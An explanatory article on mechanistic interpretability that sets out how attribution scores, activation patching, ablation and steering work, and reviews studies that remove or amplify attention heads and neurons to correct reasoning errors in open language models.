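# Finding the parts of a language model behind good reasoning, bad reasoning and harmful outputs, and using them to control it

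## How components are credited, blamed and changed

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and researchers try to find which parts of the network produced a particular stretch of output, such as the right answer to a maths problem, a mistake in the middle of a calculation, or a reply that helps someone commit a crime. Many then weaken or strengthen a part that seems to matter while the model runs, hoping to improve its reasoning or reduce harmful replies without training it again. These experiments require access to every number inside the model, so most use models with public weights, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

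Researchers use terms loosely, writing that a head "encodes" a fact or that a circuit "mediates" a refusal on the basis of quite different kinds of experiment. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half can be read as stronger than their methods support. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to wrong results. Readers need to know what each method measures to interpret its numbers.

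### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of this process that most later work adopts. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

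A layer has two blocks. The first consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and independently of each other. A head takes information from the residual streams at earlier tokens and adds a transformed copy of it to the stream at the current token. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, has 784 heads. The second block, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes the vector at each token by itself. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, write the whole step as

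$$h^{l+1} = h^l + \sum_i a_i^l + m^l$$

where $h^l$ is the residual stream on entering layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of head $i$ and $m^l$ is the output of the MLP. After the last layer the model multiplies the final state by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each block. Apart from that rescaling the final state is a plain sum, so the logits are sums too, and the lead of the right token over a wrong one breaks up into contributions from single components:

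$$\text{margin} = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}} = \sum_c o_c \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $o_c$ is what component $c$ added to the stream at the last position (the original token vector counts as one component), and $u$ is a token's column of the unembedding matrix. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this margin to a probability. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the probability would be without it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the margin, partly because it can detect components that make the right answer less likely.

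Researchers also look for units smaller than a layer or a head. An MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the incoming vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a property such as the correctness of an attempt may be spread over many neurons, so much of the work studies directions instead. A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property varies, and the dot product of an activation vector with it measures how far along the direction the activation lies.

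A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of finding directions without choosing the property in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation $x$ as a long list $a$ of mostly zero values, and to rebuild $x$ from the list:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \quad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}a + b_{\text{dec}}, \quad \text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

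The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large values in the list, which keeps most entries at zero. Each entry is a feature, with its own direction and a strength on each input. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which it is strongest. Joshi and colleagues point out that many different sparse lists can reach nearly the same loss. A feature with a persuasive name is therefore part of one workable way to divide up the activation, and low loss alone is no reason to think the model's computation divides the same way.

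### What each attribution score measures

The simplest score compares averages. Researchers collect runs that went well, $D_+$, and runs that went badly, $D_-$, record the activation $a$ at some point in the network, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) - \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p)$$

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference of means to get candidate directions for habits such as backtracking. The paper has no matched pairs of runs with and without the habit, so it subtracts the average over the entire dataset instead. Any other difference between the two sets also goes into $v$. If the bad runs are longer or concern harder problems, $v$ will partly represent length or difficulty.

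A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from an activation, typically $\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$. Here $w$ is again a direction, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activation contains information about the label that a simple formula can extract.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to an intermediate state as if it were the final one, $p^l = \text{softmax}(h^l W_U)$, which gives a list of likely tokens at every layer without any training. Lincroft and colleagues stress that this is an approximation, since later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and information the model depends on may never appear as a top token. For example, in their prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer 20 state at "Tower" has *France* as its top token and *Paris* only third. Yet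 when they copy that state into a prompt about the city of the Colosseum, the model's answer changes from *Rome* to *Paris*.

Mean differences, probes and the logit lens all leave the run as it was, and their evidence is correlational. To get causal evidence somebody has to alter a component and see what happens. In ablation, researchers replace the component's output $o$ by zero or by its average over a dataset, and record the effect on some measure $F$ of the result, for instance the margin. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the score as

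$$\Delta F(o) = F(do(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

where $\tilde{o}$ is the replacement and "do" marks a change that the experimenter imposes. If the margin falls, the component was helping; if it rises, the component was doing harm. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average a slightly better replacement than zero, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

Ablation destroys everything that a component carries, and activation patching narrows the question. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, say "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", runs the model on the first and saves its activations. A second run on the other prompt follows, with one activation overwritten by the saved one. If the output moves from *Rome* towards *Paris*, that activation carried information about which landmark was at issue. Components that would do the same for any landmark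 do not show up at all. The score is the indirect effect of component $c$,

$$IE(c) = F(x_2;\, c \leftarrow c(x_1)) - F(x_2)$$

that is, the part of the effect of swapping prompt $x_2$ for prompt $x_1$ that passes through $c$ when nothing else is swapped. Usage varies here. Li and colleagues use "causal indirect effect" for the change in token probabilities after zeroing a head, while *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) keeps the term for what remains of a patch's total effect after subtracting the component's direct contribution to the output, so that only its influence by way of later layers counts.

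Copying an activation from a run that succeeded into one that failed tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the failed run into the successful one tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can disagree. If the output requires both of two components, restoring only one has no effect, but damaging either one breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough, damaging only one has no effect, so the second test misses both.

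Patching takes a separate run for every component, which becomes expensive with hundreds of heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons. Gradient attribution estimates all the effects at once. A single backward pass gives the slope of $F$ with respect to each activation, and the estimated effect of a patch is

$$\Delta F \approx (a_{\text{patch}} - a) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

For ablation to zero, the first factor is $-a$. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, which may not hold for a large change. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers often use gradients to shortlist components, then test them by ablation or patching.

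Correlational and causal scores can diverge widely. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, measured both on Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from different stages of training, using six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight stages each. From the earliest stage on, a probe could extract the target variable almost perfectly at every size (an AUROC of at least 0.990, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the answer's margin. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, the effect was no different from that of random directions. It significantly reduced the margin in four and increased it in one. This single-author preprint tested only plain additions at one site, and Xun notes that more elaborate interventions might succeed. Still, the results make it hard to treat a probe's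 accuracy as a sign that its direction can be used to control the model. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) similarly reports that the SAE features that respond most selectively to a concept are often not the ones with the largest causal effect.

Causal evidence also has limits. In a worked example from Joshi and colleagues, a patch at one layer makes a model refuse more often. This supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not establish that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, since other pathways may also produce refusals, or that the effect will carry over to a new kind of attack.

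### Ways of changing a component

Once researchers have chosen a component, they can act on it in several ways. They can zero it, $c \leftarrow 0$, which is ablation used for a different purpose. They can scale it, $c \leftarrow \alpha c$, with $\alpha$ below 1 to weaken it and above 1 to amplify it. They can also add a vector to the residual stream, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $v$ usually comes from a difference of means, a probe or an SAE feature. These are all forms of steering, which acts while the model generates and does not permanently change it.

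The remaining option is to edit the weights by training only a chosen subset $w$ on examples of the wanted behaviour and freezing the rest. Each training step updates $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla_w L$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. The change is permanent and applies to every later input. Weight editing overlaps with steering, because scaling a head's output by a constant on every input gives the same result as scaling its output matrix once by that constant.

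Each intervention also has settings unrelated to which component is responsible. For an added vector, these include the layer, the token positions and the strength $\alpha$. Strengths can be compared between studies only if the vectors have a common scale. Venhoff and colleagues, for example, rescale each vector to the size of the average activation at its layer.

### One head, two inputs

A correct attribution may still be a poor guide to repair. In a hypothetical example, a model has to choose between a right token and a wrong one, and the margin between them is the sum of the contributions from head A, head B and all other components.

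| | Head A | Head B | All else | Margin | Margin without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | +0.9 | −1.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 (wrong) | +1.0 (right) |
| Input 2 | −0.1 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.4 (right) | −0.3 (wrong) |

Judged on input 1 alone, head B looks faulty, because the model answers incorrectly, B makes the only negative contribution, and removing B corrects the answer. On input 2, however, B supplies the model's entire lead, and removing it makes a correct answer wrong. Averaging does not help much, because B's average contribution of −0.25 over the two inputs still makes it look harmful, even though the model answers one of the two correctly with or without B.

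Other changes do better. Halving B gives margins of +0.4 and +0.05, so both answers are right, and scaling B by any factor between about 0.43 and 0.83 would also work. Doubling head A, which had not been blamed for any error, gives margins of +0.7 and +0.3. A third option is to leave A unchanged and remove B only on inputs that resemble input 1, but this requires a way to recognise those inputs before the answer is known.

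The example also shows that accuracy can hide other contributions. The model gets input 1 wrong by only 0.2, so another +0.3 from any source would have corrected the answer, and that source would have received all the credit if we had counted only right and wrong answers.

Li and colleagues report heads like B, which strengthen a wrong token at the expense of the right one, and find that removing a single head often restores the correct prediction. Real networks are more complicated than the table, because removing a head changes what every later component receives, and other components may partly compensate for the loss.

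### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A margin between two tokens suits a question with a one-token answer. Most of the behaviour at issue is longer than that. A model that reasons in a chain of thought writes steps $r_1$ to $r_n$ before its answer $y$, and Li and colleagues split the probability of the whole response to a problem $x$ accordingly:

$$p(r_1,\dots,r_n,y \mid x) = p(r_1 \mid x)\; p(r_2 \mid x, r_1) \cdots p(y \mid x, r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

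A correct final answer is the easiest outcome to check but the hardest to trace to particular components, because hundreds of tokens lead up to it. The validity of a step is easier to trace because it is more local. Li and colleagues find the first token at which a solution goes wrong and compare the components there. Errors can cancel, so a solution with an invalid step can still reach the right answer, and a sound derivation can end in a wrong answer if the model miscopies a number.

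A reasoning habit is measured by how much of the text shows it. Venhoff and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, label stretches of reasoning with categories such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty, then measured how much of the text fell under each label. A vector that doubles the amount of backtracking has changed a habit, but whether the answers improved has to be measured separately. To identify harmful replies, someone has to judge their content against a rubric, since a reply can be dangerous precisely because all its steps are valid. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore treats its scores for refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as measurements under stated rubrics and does not claim that they define good behaviour. Evidence that a component affects one of these four outcomes is not evidence about the other three.

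### Tests for a claim of control

If changing a component alters the outcome on the examples used to find it, that is initial evidence of control. Before calling it control, one would also want to see the same effect on held-out data, a comparison with random components, the opposite effect from the opposite change, a measurement of side effects, and a comparison with a prompt that asks for the behaviour.

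Held-out data have to be separate from the data used to choose any part of the intervention, including its layer and strength, because each choice can overfit to the examples used to make it. Venhoff and colleagues applied their vectors to 50 tasks they had not used before. A harder test uses different wording, another subject or longer problems. Joshi and colleagues list failures under such changes in earlier work, including model edits that revert when someone paraphrases the question and probes that break down on data that differ from their training data.

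The random-component control applies the same intervention to components or vectors picked by chance, matched for size and location. Xun expresses the result as

$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{null}}}{\sigma_{\text{null}}}$$

where $e$ is the effect of the chosen direction, and $\mu_{\text{null}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{null}}$ are the mean and spread of the effects of random ones. This control matters more than one might expect when the aim is to correct errors. A model that errs puts a high score on the wrong token, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that indiscriminate damage will tend to pull that score down and so improve the margin. Tuning is another source of false credit. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that a search over layers, positions and strengths partly adapts even random vectors to the task. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems in many languages,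 the vectors meant to capture a language reached 65.87, against 62.43 for random vectors of the same length. Those 3.4 points are what the choice of direction was worth; a comparison with the unsteered model could not have isolated them.

If a direction controls a behaviour, adding it should increase that behaviour and subtracting it should reduce it. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tested this with a vector for analogies in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Adding the vector raised one of the study's scores to 3.94, while random vectors of equal size left that score at about 3.22. Subtracting it on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered a second score from 3.22 to 2.41. To check whether the vector merely made the text simpler, the study also tried it on creative writing prompts, where the outputs got slightly longer and stayed fluent. For a head or neuron, the equivalent of reversing the sign is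 amplification, so scaling up a head thought to cause errors should produce more of them.

Steering one behaviour often changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered many behaviours in three models and scored all the others each time. Between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs tested showed a statistically significant link, whereas random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative shifted 36 other behaviours and steering for the detection of harmful intent shifted 9. A few standard benchmarks will not catch all such side effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* describes settings that preserved performance on every benchmark selected for protection but damaged abilities outside that set.

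Comparison with prompting is the most direct test of whether working on a model's internals was worthwhile. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting outperformed every steering method they tried on two Gemma-2 models, and that sparse autoencoders were not competitive. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the finding about sparse autoencoders. The comparison should also cover side effects, since prompts have them too. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the smallest of three models solved 79.0% of a small set of school maths problems without intervention. Prompting it to bring in an unrelated concept cut this to 61.0% on average, and one type of trained steering vector cut it to 10.7%.

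## Attention heads that push a model towards a wrong step

A language model that multiplies two small numbers correctly often fails with larger ones, although the larger problem only repeats the same steps more times. Li and colleagues looked for the heads that push the model towards a wrong step in such failures. Because the steps require the same skill in both problems, they could compare the heads active in a wrong step with those active in correct examples of that step.

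### Where long solutions go wrong

The study used seven tasks of adjustable length. The models had to follow a coin through a series of flips, join the last letters of a list of words, multiply large numbers, add and subtract up to 50 numbers, count objects in a description, and trace two short Python programs without running them. The study tested four open models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Worked examples in the prompt led the models to write their steps in a fixed format, which makes the same step easy to find in different solutions.

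Li and colleagues listed between five and nine possible types of error for each task and counted how often each occurred. One or two types accounted for most of the errors. Qwen2.5-7B got 46.2% of the problems right on the 50-step coin task, and 78.6% of its errors were wrongly recalled names. For example, the problem says that Matthew doesn't flip the coin, but the model writes "Alexander". The name doesn't affect the coin, so the model has presumably lost its place in the list. In multiplication, 96.3% of its errors came from taking the wrong digit of the second number or shifting a partial product by the wrong number of places.

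The dominant type of error can differ between models. LLaMA3-8B's main error on the coin task was to track the coin to the end and then miscopy its final state into the answer. Across all models and tasks, the dominant types made up between 52.1% and 100% of errors. In the tasks plotted by problem length, they accounted for most of the decline in accuracy as problems grew longer.

### Sorting the heads

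For each dominant error type, the researchers took ten cases in which the model wrote the right token at the critical point and ten in which it wrote a wrong one. (They report that five cases, or more than ten, gave similar results.) They first looked for heads that put the answer directly into the residual stream, using the score

$$s(a) = \frac{p_t(h) - p_t(h-a)}{p_t(h)}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream just after a layer's heads have added their outputs, $a$ is the output of one of those heads, and $p_t$ is the probability that the logit lens gives to the token $t$ that the model went on to write. A score of 0.8 means that 80% of this probability disappears when the head's output is subtracted. The division matters because these probabilities are tiny in the middle of the network and surge at the end. Without it, nearly all the credit goes to the last two or three layers.

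In Qwen2.5-7B a few heads, mostly in layers 20 to 26, scored around 0.8 on the coin task. The researchers call these answer-writing heads. When they replaced the token the model wrote with random vocabulary tokens, no head scored above about 0.06. Six of the top ten heads for wrong answers were also in the top ten for right answers, which makes these heads poor candidates for removal.

Li and colleagues looked for the source of the error by zeroing one head at a time at every token position, letting the rest of the network recompute, and recording how far the probability of the model's original token fell. This method also detects heads that affect the output only through later layers. About 2% of heads had a clearly larger effect than the rest. Several of these, in layers 0 and 3, were "basic" heads. Removing any one of them brought the original token's probability close to zero, whether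 that token was right or wrong. The others in the 2% fell into two groups with almost no overlap, correct processing heads, which support the model's right tokens, and erroneous processing heads, which support its wrong ones.

### Evidence that the right answer is there

When Qwen2.5-7B writes a wrong name, the right one usually ranks close behind it. Li and colleagues used the logit lens to read two answer-writing heads in the error cases, and found that the wrong token ranked 2.47 on average and the right token 4.33, out of the whole vocabulary. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the names are in the prompt, and a head that raised every one of them would also give the right name a good rank. Comparing the right name with the other names in the same problem would be a better test than comparing it with random vocabulary tokens.

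Removing heads gives stronger evidence. Zeroing any one of four erroneous processing heads raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6 in the ten error cases. The researchers had picked these heads because removing them lowers the probability of the wrong token. Most of the probability that the wrong token lost went to the right one, though it could have been spread over dozens of other names. The effect also held on 100 new errors and 300 new correct predictions from the coin and multiplication tasks. Removing a single head repaired many of the errors and, according to the paper, preserved the correct predictions, though the paper shows this as distributions of probabilities and doesn't count the answers gained and lost.

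The researchers then repeated their search for correct processing heads on the repaired cases. Of the top 15 heads, 14 (93.3%) were the same as in cases the model had got right without repair. The repaired model therefore seems to reach the right name through its usual mechanism, which supports the claim that this mechanism was available all along and that the erroneous heads had overridden it. It is much less clear what the erroneous heads compute. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads respond to local patterns in the text that work as shortcuts on shorter problems, but do not test this directly.

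### Removing heads while the model writes

So far the researchers knew which token was wrong before they chose a head. Their method for live use, test-time correction of reasoning, has to work without that knowledge:

1. They locate erroneous processing heads for the main error types in five of the tasks. A simple algorithm then picks a small set that covers every type, preferring heads that several types share. This leaves 8 candidates for Qwen2.5-7B, 9 each for Phi-3 and Qwen3-8B, and 10 for LLaMA3-8B.
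2. They sample about 20,000 problems per task, collect the model's errors, and record which candidates would repair each error if removed. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learns to predict this from the text up to that point.
3. During generation, they compute the entropy of each next-token prediction, $H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and grows as the probability spreads out. Below a threshold of 0.3, generation continues as normal.
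4. Above the threshold, the small model selects three heads. The main model predicts the token three times, with a different one of these heads zeroed each time, and the majority decides.

The selector's training loss for one error is

$$L = -\log \frac{\sum_k y_k\, e^{f_k}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

where $f_k$ is its score for candidate head $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 if removing that head repairs the error and 0 otherwise. The loss is low as long as most of the weight falls on heads that work, however it is divided among them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the selector picked a working head for 79.6% of held-out errors from the five training tasks and 53.4% of errors from the two tasks it had not seen. For LLaMA3-8B the figures were 80.8% and 35.5%.

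The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks, with about 100 problems per task. In the last column, an oracle marks exactly where the errors are, so the method intervenes only there. Problem lengths differ somewhat between models, so the rows can't be used to rank them.

| Model | Unchanged | Test-time correction | Correction with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
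| Phi-3-mini | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.1% | 64.5% | 69.2% |

Results on individual tasks vary a good deal around these averages. Qwen2.5-7B went from 48.3% to 60.4% on the coin task, and to 81.2% with the oracle. LLaMA3-8B solved none of the multiplication problems under any of the three conditions.

### What the oracle's lead says about timing

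The oracle version uses the same candidate heads and selector, and differs only in when it intervenes. For Qwen2.5-7B, better timing therefore adds another 12.8 points, nearly twice the 6.8 points the method gains without the oracle. The entropy test can lose points by missing an error or by interfering with a token that was fine, and the oracle does neither.

The paper's entropy measurements suggest that missed errors account for much of the loss. Qwen2.5-7B's entropy averaged 0.097 over 100 sampled errors on the coin task, which is far above the average for correct tokens (zero after rounding) but far below the threshold of 0.3. Since entropy is never negative, at most 32% of those errors (0.097/0.3) can have crossed the threshold. The average entropy of this model's errors was below 0.3 in all seven tasks.

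Phi-3's errors averaged above the 0.3 threshold in every task, and the method achieved about half of the oracle's gain on that model, compared with about a third on Qwen2.5-7B. The threshold cannot fully explain this difference, because LLaMA3-8B's errors averaged below it, as Qwen2.5-7B's did, and the method still achieved about half of the oracle's gain on LLaMA3-8B. Li and colleagues deliberately kept the detector simple because they wanted to study the correction. With a lower threshold, the method would catch more errors but also intervene at more correct tokens.

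Even with perfect timing, Qwen2.5-7B fails to solve 38.7% of the problems. The selector sometimes chooses the wrong head, and for a small share of errors no candidate works. The researchers left those errors out of the selector's training data.

### Would any disturbance have helped?

Disabling heads at random can also weaken a wrong token, so these gains need a random control. Li and colleagues' trained selector did better than a random one on all three tasks where they compared them (coin flips, multiplication and one of the programs), with and without the oracle. If the random selector chose among the same eight candidates, as it did when they tested the selector alone, the comparison shows that the choice among those eight matters, but not what would happen if the method zeroed heads picked from the other 776.

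They also tried banning the token the model was about to write and sampling another. This raised accuracy slightly on the coin task and lowered it substantially on the other two. Banning a wrong token can hardly make a solution worse, so many of the banned tokens must have been right. Removing a head raised accuracy on all three tasks, so if both methods acted at the same tokens, removing a head must have left most of the right ones in place.

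Training on the same data worked less well than test-time correction. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to produce the right tokens at the error positions, its average accuracy was 43.9%, compared with 48.5% for test-time correction. LOFIT, an existing method that fine-tunes the outputs of selected heads, scored 55.8% on the 50-step coin task after training on problems of that length, while test-time correction scored 60.4%.

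The overall damage to correct answers looks small. Accuracy fell in only one of the 28 combinations of the four main models and seven tasks, from 68.8% to 67.8% for LLaMA3-8B on counting objects. These are net figures, however, so solutions that the method repaired can offset ones that it broke.

The gains are also smaller on tasks less similar to the training tasks. On Big-GSM, a set of school maths problems with long solutions, Qwen2.5-7B improved by 1.7 points and Phi-3 by 1.4, and for Phi-3 the reported margins of error overlap. The gain was larger in a small test on DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to check and revise its own steps. Li and colleagues found one head for each of three tasks and removed it at tokens where the model was uncertain. Average accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and the responses became 13.6% shorter.

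Head 11 of layer 3 in Qwen2.5-7B is a real example of the hypothetical head B, and it shows why the method needs a selector. It is one of the basic heads on the coin task, so removing it ruins both right and wrong predictions. It is also one of the eight candidates for removal, and Li and colleagues zeroed it to repair digit errors in multiplication.

### Zeroing up to 800 heads

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) removed many attention heads at once, without a selector to choose them for each input. They used StarCoder2 code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters on ten tasks that required filling in missing pieces of real Java files, including variable names, operators, text strings and line endings.

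Katzy and colleagues ranked the heads indirectly. Each head produces an attention pattern, a grid of numbers for how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. The researchers compressed these grids with an image model, then used a clustering algorithm to sort each head's patterns into types. A decision-tree classifier used the types present in a run to predict whether the code model's completion was correct, and it was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. Finally, they computed SHAP values, which divide a classifier's prediction among its inputs, to measure how much each head contributed to a prediction of "correct" or "incorrect".

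They then zeroed between 1 and 800 heads, starting with those that had the most positive or the most negative SHAP values, and tested the model on 1,000 completions it had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. As controls, they zeroed heads with values near zero and heads chosen at random. They measured the number of errors repaired minus the number of correct completions lost.

Removing a few high-ranking heads increased the number of correct completions. The largest net gain was 271, for line endings in the 15B model. For text strings, where the classifier did worst, the largest was 112, in the 3B model. Removing more heads abruptly made every correct completion wrong and corrected none of the wrong ones. In the 3B model, this happened on text strings after removing 200 heads with positive values or 100 with negative values, and on line endings after removing 400 with positive values or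 200 with negative values. Accuracy declined gradually when the removed heads were random or had values near zero, so the ranking does find heads that affect accuracy.

Positive SHAP values are supposed to mark attention heads associated with correct completions, and negative values those associated with errors. But removing either kind improved performance at first and later made it collapse, so the SHAP ranking does not identify which heads do harm. The ranking is correlational evidence because SHAP values explain the predictions of the classifier, which only observes the code model.

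The headline gain also depends on the test set. The 271 completions are 13.6% of 2,000, half of which were wrong by design. Let $r$ be the share of wrong completions that an intervention repairs and $b$ the share of right ones that it breaks. For a model with accuracy $p$, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,b$$

A net gain of 271 means that $r - b = 0.271$. Suppose, for illustration, that $r = 0.35$ and $b = 0.079$. The gain is then 13.6 points at an accuracy of 50%, but only 0.7 points at 80%, and at 90% the model loses 3.6 points. The result for line endings needs extra caution because the right token there is presumably almost always a line break, so removing heads that suppress line breaks would look like repairing errors. Also, 271 is the best result from a sweep over many different numbers of heads, so choosing the number of heads in advance might give a smaller gain.

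Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete inside the model, that removing a few heads settles the competition, and that the collapse comes when the last working circuit breaks. This resembles Li and colleagues' account for single tokens, but here it is a conjecture, which Katzy and colleagues say needs more research.

### Removing heads without losing correct answers

On this evidence, researchers can remove a head linked to errors with little harm if they remove it only for a single token where the model is already uncertain, and if the head is chosen to suit the context. Removing it permanently is much riskier, since it may also help produce correct answers.

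Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, gave Llama-3.3-70B school maths problems with an irrelevant clause inserted, which can make the model choose the wrong operations. They found that some of the attention heads that draw on this clause wrote towards the wrong plan and others wrote against it. Amplifying the heads that wrote against the wrong plan recovered 51% of the failures. In the earlier two-head example, this corresponds to doubling head A and leaving B alone. Ablating either group, even the heads that wrote towards the wrong plan, made accuracy collapse on problems that the model normally solves. *COMPASS* also steers heads instead of deleting them, using those that carry a direction associated with correct attempts.

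Amplifying heads does not always improve accuracy much, though. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to identify heads involved in calculation and other functions. Suppressing the calculation heads in Llama3.1-8B cut its score on 100 school maths problems from 82% to 38%, while pushing the same heads towards their activity on correct answers raised it only to 84%. For Qwen3-8B, suppression cut the score from 94% to 34%, and amplification left it at 94%.

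The researchers also suppressed random heads as a control, using a different set of questions, and the results for calculation were mixed. In Llama3.1-8B, 66.2% of answers stayed close to the original when they suppressed the calculation heads, compared with 83.1% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. Suppressing random heads did more damage in Llama3.2-3B, where 69.7% of answers stayed close to the original, compared with 80.1% for the calculation heads. A lower score also doesn't always mean worse arithmetic. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes models that, after losing selected heads, kept writing plausible steps without ever stating an answer, or mixed in quantities from the worked example in the prompt.

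Some errors cannot be traced to a single attention head. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and calculates correctly from there. In the five open models they examined in detail, no single attention head accounted for the wrong sign. Most of the push towards it came from a few late MLP layers, which also produce the sign when the model gets it right.

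## Neurons credited with the final answer of a long solution

To find the attention heads behind an error, researchers started from the token where the solution went wrong. Usually nobody has marked that token, and the only information available is whether the final answer is right. The answer may come long after the steps that determined it. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small maths model, writes about 550 tokens per problem on the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained on the solutions of a larger reasoning model, writes about 4,000. A component that shapes the plan at token 40, for example, affects the answer mainly through the text that follows.

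Ablation could measure how much each component affects the final answer, but the model would have to write a new solution for every component and every problem. The residual stream at one layer of the Qwen model has 1,536 numbers. Zeroing each one separately on 100 problems would take 153,600 solutions, or about 84 million tokens. Gradients take much less computation, but they need a measure that changes smoothly with the activations. Correctness jumps from 0 to 1, and the model picks a discrete token at every step, so the gradient of correctness can't be computed directly.

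*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), a method that uses the policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who removed attention heads.)

### From a reward to a score for each neuron

Let $\tau = (a_1,\dots,a_T)$ be a solution, $R(\tau)$ its reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and $\pi(\tau; h)$ the probability that the model writes it when its activations are $h$. The expected reward is

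$$J(h) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau; h)\, R(\tau)$$

The reward of a given solution is fixed, but the probability of writing that solution does change smoothly with $h$. The derivative of $\pi$ equals $\pi$ times the derivative of $\log \pi$, and the log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. This gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h} = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(\tau)\, \frac{\partial}{\partial h_t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; h_t)\right]$$

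where $s_t$ is the problem plus the text before token $t$. In practice, researchers sample some solutions and compute how a small change in an activation would alter the probability of each token the model wrote. They then weight the result by how the solution turned out.

With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong solutions would count for nothing. Subtracting a constant from the reward fixes this without changing the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1. IPG samples a group of three or five solutions to the same problem and replaces the reward with an advantage:

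$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

If two of five solutions are right, each token in a right solution has a weight of about +1.22 and each token in a wrong one about −0.82. Within a solution, a decisive step gets the same weight as a filler word like "so", and only averaging over many solutions can tell them apart. A group whose solutions are all right or all wrong contributes nothing under this reward.

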